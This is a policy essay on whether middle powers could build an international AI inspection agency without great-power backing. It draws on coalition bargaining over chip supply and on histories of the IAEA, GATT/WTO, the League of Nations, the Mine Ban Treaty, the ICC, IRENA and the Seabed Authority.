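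Middle powers can have influence without matching this spending. ASML's machines, for example, are valuable because nobody else makes them. But the spending gap means that a US cutoff would hurt middle powers quickly. Even Japan's planned computing cluster for its Noetra project would use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, whose supply the United States could restrict. Chinese open-weight models offer a partial substitute, but relying on them would reduce the coalition's leverage over China.

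The June order against foreign access to two Anthropic models also cut off Americans, because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and had to suspend the models for everyone. A broad cutoff therefore harms the United States too, but the government still imposed one.

American officials could also pressure countries one at a time. Brookings expects them to consider license conditions on processors, stricter cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors and threats to security cooperation. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes a European AI policy already shaped by commitments made to avoid American tariffs and export controls. Those commitments include large purchases of American AI chips and hundreds of billions of euros of investment in the United States.

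Using supply leverage can also destroy it, because each use gives the target another reason to develop its own supply. ASML's finance chief has warned that new restrictions would make Chinese companies develop competing machines faster. The United States would have the same incentive if the Netherlands or South Korea cut it off, and it already has the memory chipmaker Micron and a large equipment industry. Replacing EUV technology would probably take China or the United States years, so the threat could still work in the short term.

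### Whether one member would defect

An example shows why pressure on individual members is so effective. Ten middle powers stop selling chip components to a frontier AI state until it accepts inspections. If the pressure works, each gains 30 from greater safety. They think the chance of success is 50 percent, so each expects a benefit of 15. Each ordinary member loses 4 in sales and 6 from the state's retaliatory tariffs. Staying in the coalition is worth 15 − 4 − 6 = 5 to each ordinary member, which is better than having no coalition.

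The frontier AI state then offers to remove the tariffs for any member that resumes sales. If one ordinary member accepts, the chance of success falls only to 40 percent. That member no longer pays any of the costs but still expects a benefit of 12, because safety benefits everyone.

The calculation is different for the only supplier of an essential machine. It loses 8 in sales, but if it leaves, the chance of success falls to 5 percent.

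| | Ordinary member | Only supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying | 15 − 4 − 6 = 5 | 15 − 8 − 6 = 1 |
| Value of leaving | 40% of 30 = 12 | 5% of 30 = 1.5 |
| What would make it stay | A penalty for leaving of more than 7 | Compensation of more than 0.5 |

The coalition can keep its only supplier with a surprisingly small payment, because the supplier knows that the coalition will probably fail without it. But the frontier AI state knows this too. If it offers the supplier an additional 5 to leave, the other members must offer more than 5.5 to keep it. If the supplier leaves, the remaining members will have an expected benefit of 1.5 and costs of 10, so they will leave as well.

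The coalition could discourage members from leaving by reserving some benefits for them. Brookings suggests giving countries access to shared computing power, models and contracts only while they contribute. The coalition could also compensate suppliers for lost sales, which would be difficult but possible for a group of rich countries. It needs to set up both arrangements before a dispute begins, because a government under pressure will not wait for its partners to negotiate a compensation fund.

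The Netherlands already has divided commitments. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica while lobbying Washington against the bill on ASML's exports (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). It later signed both the September call and the Paris Call. Neither call requires sanctions, so signing them was not defection. But Brookings considers the wording of the State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" broad enough to cover a middle-power effort with no link to China. If the United States enforced the letter that broadly, the Dutch government might have to choose between these commitments.

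### What pressure can do for inspection

Inspections would still need the host state's consent under any of these forms of pressure. Pressure could give a government more reason to agree, but a government that agrees under pressure can later delay visits, limit what inspectors see or withdraw its consent.

Some checks need less cooperation. Besides inspections, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers financial records and whistleblowers, which can both reveal a suspicious project from outside. However, many purchases have legitimate uses, and bank secrecy can hide others. Suppliers could also provide evidence. For example, South Korea could require memory makers to report their sales, which would help an agency estimate how many AI chips each country is getting. Tracking chips after delivery is harder without the United States, because it requires agreement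 on manufacturing standards and American companies design most of the chips.

The coalition could start by inspecting data centers on its own territory, including those that American companies build there. The host government could make inspection a condition of the building permit or electricity contract, and a company that badly needed the electricity might accept. Members would need common terms to stop companies from choosing the country with the weakest rules. A company could still move its most sensitive training back to the United States.

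## Organizations that a great power founded or abandoned

No international organization inspects AI developers yet, so evidence on whether one needs a great power has to come from other fields. The United States proposed the IAEA, the International Trade Organization and the League of Nations, but it joined only the IAEA. The trade organization never opened, while the League lasted 26 years without the United States.

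### Eisenhower's nuclear agency

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers put some of their uranium and plutonium into a common pool. An international agency would hold the material and share it out for peaceful uses such as power stations. He hoped that smaller stockpiles would eventually leave neither superpower with enough for a surprise attack. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until 1981, describes what followed in his *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997).

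The Soviet Union dismissed the plan at first because it wanted states to renounce nuclear weapons before anything else. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that the plan would spread weapons-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, later recalled having to explain to his secretary of state that Molotov understood the technology better than the secretary did. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent the spread, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

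In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the International Atomic Energy Agency with or without Soviet participation. It negotiated a draft with seven other states, including five it had brought in because they produced uranium. They planned to found the agency first and invite everyone else afterwards. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235. Fischer thinks its agreement to join would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to join, since the others would have written the rules without it. During the talks, it obtained a clause requiring the agency to report security questions to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto.

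The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took effect in July 1957, after 81 states had approved it. All members shared the administrative costs. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match other countries' contributions made before July 1960. Austria wanted to host the headquarters as a sign of its return to international life after the postwar occupation. It later built the agency a permanent home and rented it to the agency for one schilling a year.

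### Inspections that both superpowers wanted

The United States then bypassed the agency it had sponsored. Fischer recalled in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for the agency was likely to happen soon. The common pool of nuclear material never formed. Many members of Congress preferred to supply material directly to countries they trusted, and by the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

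In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organization of six Western European countries, inspect its own members. The American representative on the IAEA's board warned Washington that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about uniting Western Europe and tying West Germany to it. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed the Soviet Union's best reason to support inspections, because West Germany was the country it most wanted the IAEA to watch.

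India led the opposition to inspections, often with Soviet support. Its delegate, Homi Bhabha, objected that the proposed rules on plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that needed the agency's help. Two middle powers, Canada and Japan, got inspections started. Canada had in effect donated uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked the IAEA to apply safeguards to it, partly to break the deadlock. The board approved the request in January 1959. Two years later it adopted general rules for small reactors over Indian and Soviet opposition, and in 1962 inspectors made their first check, on a research reactor in Norway.

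The superpowers began to look for common ground on arms control after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The following February, the IAEA's board extended its inspection rules to reactors of any size, with no votes against. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China followed in 1964, so both superpowers had reason to fear that many more countries would do the same. In 1968 they backed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, an idea that Ireland had formally proposed about ten years earlier. States without nuclear weapons that joined the treaty had to accept IAEA inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities.

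The United States could found the International Atomic Energy Agency without the Soviet Union's consent, but it took 15 years, and both governments changing their minds, for inspectors to get a large role. The inspectors still missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, and its discovery in 1991 led members to strengthen the inspection system.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the precedent people most often cite for an AI inspectorate, but the superpowers agreed mainly to the inspection of other countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear weapon states to accept inspections, and they have voluntarily opened only some civilian sites. An AI agency with the same exemption could not require the United States or China to accept inspections.

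### The trade organization that Congress would not approve

After the Second World War the United States proposed an International Trade Organization (ITO) with rules on tariffs, employment, commodity prices, foreign investment and monopolies. Fifty-three governments signed the final act of the Havana conference in March 1948. Several had resisted American demands for freer trade and won exceptions for countries that were short of foreign currency or building up new industries.

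Those concessions made it harder to win support for the charter in the United States. Protectionists disliked the lower tariffs, supporters of free trade disliked the exceptions, and business groups thought the charter protected foreign investment too weakly. Congress never held a final vote. In December 1950 the Truman administration announced that it would stop asking Congress to approve the charter.

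Other governments chose not to go ahead, although the charter allowed 20 states to bring it into force without the United States. Only Liberia had accepted the charter without conditions, and Australia had made its approval depend on American membership. The United States was by far the largest economy, and access to its market was much of what the others hoped to gain, so an ITO without it had little to offer them.

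The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) survived. Twenty-three governments had concluded it in October 1947 to protect their first tariff cuts until the International Trade Organization (ITO) opened. The US president could accept it without a new vote because Congress had already given him the power to negotiate tariffs. GATT had no formal organization of its own and borrowed its staff from the commission that was preparing for the ITO. Members shared the costs according to their trade.

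Under GATT, average tariffs among its main members nevertheless fell from roughly 22 percent in 1947 to below 5 percent after its last round of negotiations. GATT's weakness was enforcement. A panel could rule that a country had broken the rules, but the ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing country could block it.

The United States backed both the International Trade Organization and the more modest General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and the modest one succeeded because it needed less domestic political support. This is one reason to separate an AI agency's modest functions from inspections, but the remaining functions may take a long time to establish, since governments did not create a full trade organization until 1995.

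### How the WTO recruited its members

Canada, which was not a great power, proposed the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1990, and the European Community soon presented its own plan. The United States was wary of a new organization and accepted one only in the last days of the negotiations, in December 1993. Congress approved it a year later by ordinary majorities in both houses.

The two largest traders mattered much more in bringing other countries in. They wanted new rules on patents, services and investment, which many developing countries opposed. Under GATT, a country could decline an additional agreement and keep its access to other members' markets, and most developing countries had declined several agreements concluded in 1979.

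The United States and the European Community took away the option of keeping the old tariff commitments without accepting the new rules. They put those commitments and nearly all the new rules into a package that a country had to accept or reject as a whole. They then joined the WTO and withdrew from the original GATT. A country that stayed in the original GATT would have kept its rights under an agreement that no longer included the two biggest markets. The WTO had more than 110 members by the end of 1995, when the original GATT expired.

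This was a very effective way to recruit reluctant states, and it fits Drezner's theory that smaller countries give in when the largest markets agree. But it worked only because the two largest markets acted together and could deny outsiders access. Nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits of a lower risk of an AI catastrophe. If the United States had left GATT by itself, exporters could have turned to Europe, just as a government that disliked American conditions on AI could now turn to China.

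The WTO was stronger than GATT because a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Countries could appeal to a permanent Appellate Body. The United States later decided that this body had exceeded its powers and blocked the appointment of new judges. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear appeals, so a country that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. The WTO still has its members and staff, but the United States, which helped found it and remains a member, has disabled its main means of enforcement.

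### The League without the United States

Woodrow Wilson called for an association of nations in January 1918 and chaired the commission that drafted the League of Nations' charter in Paris a year later. Many senators objected to Article 10, which committed members to defend each other against aggression. They feared it would weaken Congress's power to decide on war. The Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, offered to approve the treaty with reservations, but Wilson told Democrats to reject them. In the final vote, in March 1920, the treaty received 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two-thirds required.

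The League of Nations had already opened that January, and 42 states became founding members. Four great powers, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, had permanent seats on its Council, and Britain paid the largest share of the budget, about a tenth. An organization can therefore start without the great power that proposed it, as long as other great powers are willing to take its place.

The League of Nations settled a dispute between Sweden and Finland over the Åland Islands in 1921, and in 1925 it persuaded Greece to withdraw its troops from Bulgaria. It did much worse when a great power was the aggressor. After the Assembly condemned Japan's occupation of Manchuria in 1933, Japan kept the territory and announced that it would leave the League.

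Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 shows more clearly how American absence weakened the League. Members stopped buying Italian goods and restricted loans, but they did not cut off oil. A League committee estimated that an embargo could exhaust Italy's supplies in about three and a half months if the United States kept its exports at their normal level, which it had not promised to do. Britain and France also hesitated because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. The League might well have failed in Ethiopia even with the United States as a member, since Congress was then passing laws to keep the country out of foreign wars.

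The United States did join some of the League's less political work. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, paid for much of the League's health program. In 1934 Congress passed a joint resolution approving membership in the International Labour Organization, which the same peace treaty had created. This is some evidence that a country can return to one part of a system after rejecting the whole, though it took the United States 14 years.

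Germany, Japan and Italy left the League of Nations in the 1930s, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for invading Finland. It had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in April 1946.

### How often international organizations die

Many international organizations have ended, as the League did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had ended within 20 years.

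Many of the organizations that ended did not fail completely. Successors replaced 61 of them, as the UN replaced the League of Nations, and another 40 merged into other bodies. Governments dissolved 58, and 48 ended through inactivity.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how each feature of an organization affects its risk of ending at any given time. Each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 percent lower, though successful organizations also attract more members. Technical and scientific bodies had a risk about 40 percent lower than economic ones. With mergers and replacements excluded, security organizations had a risk about 80 percent higher than economic ones. An AI agency that compared test methods would be more like a technical body, while one that inspected data centers to prevent a catastrophe would be more like a security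 organization.

Timing also made a large difference. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) compared 1939–1949, when power shifted rapidly among the leading states, with the calmer years 1968–1978.

| | 1939–1949 | 1968–1978 |
|---|---|---|
| All organizations that died | 30% | 9% |
| Organizations under ten years old that died | 55% | 15% |

A new AI agency might well face a rapid shift in power if one country's AI moved far ahead of the others'.

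An international organization's survival can depend on which great powers control the territory it oversees, as two European river commissions show. The Danube commission could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding rules without its members' approval, which is more than most proposals would give an AI agency. Germany stopped cooperating with it in 1936 and declared it dissolved in 1940. After the war, the Soviet Union dominated most of the countries along the river and set up a new system without the Western powers. The Rhine stayed under Western control, and its commission, which dates from 1815, still operates. Legal authority like the Danube commission's would not help an AI agency much if hostile great powers controlled the data centers.

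Larger organizations seem less likely to die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* found only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones. Great powers usually belong to the major organizations, and their membership may help these organizations survive, but bigger budgets and more useful work may also help.

### What happens when members leave

Even a founder that joins may leave later. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, examined 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014 and counted 136 deaths, about a quarter of the total. Their share is lower than Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's mainly because they counted an organization as surviving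 if another had absorbed or replaced it, as the WTO replaced GATT.

They also used a Cox model, with controls for region, purpose, size and the world wars. The ratios below follow from their coefficients.

| Who announced a withdrawal | Risk of death the next year, compared with no such withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times as high, but not statistically significant |
| A founding member | 5.3 times as high, and statistically significant |
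| An economically powerful member | Close to zero |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that an average withdrawal does not make an international organization more likely to die. But their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect, because the data fit anything from less than half the normal risk to about six times as much. An earlier version of the study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose with the share of members leaving, but the published article did not find this, so the result evidently depends on how the researchers set up the model.

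The figure for founders is more worrying for an agency with a single sponsor, but a founder can leave because the organization is already declining. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982, when demand for tin was already falling. The council could not stop the price from collapsing three years later, and it ended in 1990. It would probably have failed even if both countries had stayed.

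The result for powerful members is weak evidence that organizations survive when the United States leaves. The estimated risk of death is almost exactly zero, which is implausible. Models usually produce such a figure when no organization in a small group happened to die in the period measured, here one year. Five of the 51 organizations that powerful members left did eventually die. "Powerful" also covers any state with one of the three largest economies in an organization, so Australia counted when it left an association of bauxite producers.

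The United States withdrew from 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011. All 12 survived, and it later rejoined six. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals by all countries from 1914 to 2022 and finds that about half of the states that leave come back. It advises organizations to stay open to that possibility.

An organization can survive an exit and still lose much of its capacity. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the 1990s, the organization lost a quarter of its budget. It cut its staff and reformed, and Denmark and Switzerland increased their voluntary contributions. Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits do not prompt others,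 but that other states are more likely to leave after a powerful one does.

### Organizations missing from the data

These studies include only organizations that opened, so they cannot show whether founding one requires a great power. They omit the ITO and any proposals that governments dropped because no powerful state supported them. If there were many such proposals, the studies make founding an organization without a great power look easier than it is. Neither research project recorded which organizations had a great-power sponsor, so their survival figures do not directly test whether sponsorship helps an organization last.

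Single cases are even easier to misuse. Someone arguing that an agency needs American leadership could cite the IAEA's success and the League's collapse, and omit that the United States undercut the IAEA in 1958 and that four other great powers sat on the League's Council. Someone arguing the opposite could cite Canada's proposal for the WTO and omit how the United States and the European Community recruited its members. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found a similar bias among scholars, who had written a great deal about why NATO outlived the Cold War but rarely compared it with alliances that dissolved.

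The ITO is the best evidence here that a great power can be necessary, because 20 governments were free to start it without the United States and did not. But the ITO's main benefit was access to markets, and the United States had the biggest one. Organizations that smaller states founded are a better guide for tasks that do not depend on market access.

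## Organizations founded without the great powers

Smaller states have created several international organizations and treaties that the great powers at first refused to join. Any one of them shows that such a body can be founded without a great power. They are more useful as evidence on whether a body founded this way attracts members, changes how states behave and lasts.

The United States, China and Russia all stayed out of the following four organizations at first. France and the United Kingdom, which also have vetoes in the Security Council, eventually joined all four.

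| | Main founders | What the United States, China and Russia did later | Members in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Canada, Austria, Norway and others | None joined | 161, after five withdrawals |
| International Criminal Court (1998) | A group of about 60 states, including Canada and Germany | None joined, and the United States imposed sanctions | 125, of which seven are leaving |
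| International Renewable Energy Agency (2009) | Germany, Denmark and Spain | All joined by 2015, but the United States has decided to leave | About 170 |
| International Seabed Authority (1994) | Mostly developing countries | China and Russia joined, but the United States did not | About 170 |

### Canada's treaty against landmines

The Geneva talks on landmines worked by consensus, so the countries that made and used mines could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign one in Ottawa 14 months later. Austria wrote the first draft, a network of campaign groups lobbied for the treaty, and the final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for a nine-year delay and an exception for Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997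 without the United States.

The Mine Ban Treaty outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosives left over from wars fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. In 2025, clearance teams destroyed 115,000 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

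The treaty's effect on non-members is harder to judge. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it to stop exports. The treaty may have made that decision harder to reverse, but only for a time. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. It also reports widespread use by Russia and Myanmar. Russia, Myanmar, India and South Korea still seem to produce mines.

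Mines and unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which was a member of the Mine Ban Treaty that year. States outside the treaty gave up mines when they had little use for them, but armies at war kept laying them.

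Members can also leave. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five cited the threat from Russia. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. Ukraine could not leave because a withdrawal does not take effect while a state is at war. It claims instead to have suspended some of its obligations, but the Landmine Monitor's editors dispute that it can, according to UN News (2025).

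Countries withdrew from the treaty because a neighboring great power outside it made them feel unsafe, not because Canada had stopped leading. Middle powers that accepted limits on AI might likewise abandon them if an American or Chinese system threatened their security.

### A court that claims authority over outsiders

In July 1998, governments meeting in Rome adopted the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC) by 120 votes to 7. The United States and China voted against it. Russia signed the treaty but never ratified it. The court opened in 2002 to try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so.

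By the end of 2025, the International Criminal Court had convicted nine people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, all of them from African countries. That is a small number for 23 years of work, but the court may also prevent crimes. Political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons found in 2016 that it seemed to deter some governments, and some rebel groups that wanted international legitimacy, from killing civilians.

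The International Criminal Court has no police, so it depends on its member countries to make arrests. Vladimir Putin, whom it wants for alleged war crimes in Ukraine, skipped a 2023 summit in South Africa but visited Mongolia in 2024 and Tajikistan in 2025, and neither member arrested him. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but its former president Rodrigo Duterte is in custody in the Netherlands because leaving does not cancel responsibility for earlier crimes (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*).

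Great powers have found the International Criminal Court useful against other countries. In 2011 the United States, China and Russia all voted in the Security Council to refer Libya to it. But they object when it investigates them or their allies. The court's treaty gives it jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory, whatever the nationality of the accused, so its jurisdiction extended to Americans in Afghanistan and Israelis in Gaza. Van den Berg (2026) reports in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* that the United States wants the court to try only citizens of member states.

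The United States argues that a treaty should not bind a state that never accepted it. The U.S. State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026) accuses the court of an "assault on state sovereignty". The usual reply is that France can already try an American who commits a murder there, and can agree to let an international court hear the case instead. This reply is weaker for serving heads of state, who normally have immunity in foreign courts. Several diplomats from member states privately told van den Berg that the court's power over these leaders could be clarified.

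The first Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's prosecutor and a senior colleague in 2020. The Biden administration lifted those sanctions in 2021, but Trump imposed new ones on court officials in 2025. By August 2026 the sanctions covered nine of the 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors, as Corder (2026) reported in *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole court. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that a 180-day license lets the court keep operating while members show progress on American concerns. After 7 April 2027, the United States could punish companies and individuals that provide services to the court, even if they are not American.

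The International Criminal Court cannot easily do without banks and software suppliers that also need the American market. It has decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. Its members had to move their 2026 assembly from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions and visa restrictions (ICC, 2026, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*). Sanctions could hurt an AI agency more, because it would also need American chips, cloud services and models.

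American pressure has also led some members to start leaving the court. In July the United States began urging all 125 to leave. Chad announced its withdrawal four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership, according to Quell. Venezuela, Nauru and Tajikistan also gave notice. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced their exits the year before, so seven states are now leaving, according to Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026).

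None of the seven pays much of the court's budget. Hungary, which had planned to leave, decided to stay after a change of government. Members have been less firm about defending the court. In the ICC's *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*, their governing bureau called for the sanctions to end, but van den Berg found no agreement among members on reforms that might satisfy the United States. The court has lasted 24 years without a great power, and April 2027 will be its hardest test.

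### Why the great powers joined Germany's energy agency

Germany, Denmark and Spain thought the International Energy Agency, whose members were rich oil-importing countries, paid too little attention to renewable energy. They led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which 75 states founded in Bonn in January 2009. The United States signed five months later, under a new president, and became a full member in 2011. China followed in 2014 and Russia in 2015.

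The great powers had little reason to stay out of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), because it cannot tell a country to close a coal plant. It publishes data on costs and capacity, advises governments and helps train officials. The founders also put its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, after the United Arab Emirates offered generous funding, and the location helped show that the agency was more than a European project.

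IRENA's effect on energy use is hard to measure. Solar power spread quickly after 2009 among both members and non-members, mainly because panels became much cheaper, and much of that growth would have happened without the agency. IRENA's data probably helped some governments plan, and governments used its analysis when they agreed in 2023 to aim to triple renewable capacity by 2030.

The American exit will test whether IRENA can manage without its largest contributor. The United States decided in January 2026 to leave 66 bodies, including IRENA, according to pv magazine's *US withdraws from IRENA* (2026). It had provided more than a fifth of IRENA's core budget. IRENA's director-general, Francesco La Camera, said the agency could manage, and noted that a member must keep paying until the end of the year in which it formally gives notice.

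Germany is an awkward example of a middle power here because it led the field that IRENA covered, installing about half of the world's new solar capacity in 2009. No middle power has a comparable position in frontier AI.

### Rules rewritten for a country that did not join

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, made the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. It provided for an International Seabed Authority that would license mining there and share the proceeds. The Authority's own company, the Enterprise, would also mine, and private companies would have to sell it their technology. President Ronald Reagan rejected these provisions, along with limits on production and a procedure that could change the rules for a state without its consent.

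Most other industrial countries also stayed out. By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed, but almost all were from developing countries, and the Authority would have lacked the states with the money and technology to mine. Negotiators therefore rewrote the seabed rules before they took effect. The 1994 agreement removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer, and it required the Enterprise to work on commercial terms. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's Council if it joined, and set voting rules that would let a small group of large economies block decisions.

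President Bill Clinton signed the new agreement and sent it to the Senate, which has never held a final vote on it. The United States was a provisional member until that status expired in 1998, and has attended as an observer since. But the concessions helped bring in Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, China and Russia, which had all joined by 1997.

For a long time the International Seabed Authority influenced even American companies. Lockheed Martin held American exploration licenses, but it also obtained contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary, because a claim that other countries recognized was easier to finance. No company mined the international seabed commercially, although high costs probably explain this at least as much as international law.

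In April 2025 Trump ordered his government to speed up seabed mining under a 1980 American law. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) changed its rules so that a company can apply for exploration and commercial mining together (Gibson Dunn, *US Moves to Reduce Deep-Sea Mining Permit Times Under New NOAA Rule*, 2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had worked through the International Seabed Authority with Nauru as its sponsor, applied to NOAA instead. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometers of the Pacific.

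NOAA found in March that the application complied with American law (Northey, 2026, *NOAA advances deep-sea mining bid*). China called Trump's order a violation of international law. About 40 countries want a moratorium on deep-sea mining (Duran, 2026, *TMC Clears US Permit Hurdle Amid Deep-Sea Mining Debate*), but neither they nor the Authority can revoke an American permit.

The Authority's members still have some leverage. The Metals Company relies on a mining ship from a Swiss-based firm and has planned to process minerals in Japan, and both Switzerland and Japan are members. If they were prepared to confront the United States, they could make the project more expensive, much as the Netherlands could make advanced chips harder to produce.

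### Other agreements without American leadership

Four famous cases are a small sample, probably biased toward success. *Cooperating without America*, edited by Brem and Stiles, covers a wider set, including agreements on small arms, child soldiers, climate change and genetically modified organisms. It tests whether theories based on power, shared interests or ideas best explain each case. The outcomes of these cases were very uneven.

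The UN's 2001 program against the illegal trade in small arms needed consensus. The United States opposed limits on civilian ownership and a ban on supplying rebel groups, so the final text included neither. The campaign against child soldiers also compromised, but it gained more. Many governments wanted a minimum age of 18 for all military service, but the protocol they adopted in 2000 let armies accept younger volunteers. This suited the United States, which recruited 17-year-olds, and it ratified the protocol in 2002.

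The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety lets an importing country assess the risks of living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds, and refuse them. The United States is not a member, but American exporters have to deal with their customers' rules. Robert Falkner's chapter in the book describes the protocol as built without, and even against, the dominant state. It worked because members controlled entry to their own markets, but importers could not decide what American farmers grew at home.

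The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only when it covered at least 55 percent of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36 percent and refused to join, which gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power. Russia ratified the protocol in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. China was a member but had no emissions target. Countries with targets generally met them, yet world emissions rose by more than 40 percent between 1997 and 2012.

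### The price of a late member

Great powers are most likely to join later when membership requires little change from them. IRENA required little beyond dues, and the protocol on child soldiers matched what the American armed forces already did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let France and China keep their nuclear weapons, and they joined only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature.

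Great powers usually want an exemption or a veto. The United States sought an exception for Korea in the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, protection for its citizens from the International Criminal Court, and the power to block decisions in the International Seabed Authority. An AI agency could safely guarantee the United States a seat on its council, but it would lose most of its influence over frontier AI if it exempted American developers from its main rules.

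Founders also have to decide when to make concessions. The Seabed Authority's members changed their rules before the United States had committed itself, and they could not take the changes back when the Senate failed to act. The founders of an AI agency could offer concessions that expire unless the country they are meant for ratifies the charter by a certain date.

How a great power treats an organization it never joins depends heavily on whether the organization claims authority over it. The United States criticized the mine ban treaty but did not impose sanctions on its members, because the treaty bound only them. It attacked the International Criminal Court because the court could prosecute Americans. An AI agency founded by middle powers might be left alone if it regulated only its members' companies, but it would then miss most frontier development. If it tried to restrain American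 companies, it would invite the kind of pressure the court now faces.

A great power's expectations about the future also matter. *Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) models a leading country's choice between trade based on rules and trade based on power. In the model, only a dominant country can switch to rules, but later, weaker leaders may keep them because they expect to lose the lead themselves. The rules can last when leadership changes often and countries are patient.

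The model assumes that the leading country sets up the system, so it does not rule out agreements like the mine ban. It also suggests why a great power might accept an AI agency. If the United States thought China could soon overtake it, it would have reason to accept common rules that would protect it later. It would gain much less from such rules if it expected advanced AI to make its lead permanent.

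### Who controls what the agency would govern

The choice between these analogies depends mainly on whether the outsiders control what the organization governs. IRENA could work without the great powers because it didn't need their permission to collect energy data. The mine ban could partly work because every government controls its own mines, and a field without mines is safer whatever Russia does. The criminal court can act only when a suspect comes within a member's reach. Seabed minerals belong to no state, but any country with a capable company can take them.

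By this test, an agency that tried to limit frontier AI development in the United States and China would most resemble the Seabed Authority. Its position would be worse, because seabed miners wanted an internationally recognized claim to a piece of the ocean floor, while AI developers do not need an international license to train a model in either country.

The best argument against the seabed comparison is that it understates how much AI developers depend on other countries. They sell their products almost everywhere, while The Metals Company has yet to mine anything, and they use foreign equipment throughout their supply chains. On the other hand, seabed mining moved so slowly that governments could spend 12 years rewriting the rules, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

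IRENA is a better model for an agency that assesses AI and advises governments. However, solar panel prices are public, while companies hold much of the evidence about dangerous AI. Few people also thought that merely studying renewable energy would hold back their country. The United States voted against the UN's AI panel even though the panel could not regulate anything.

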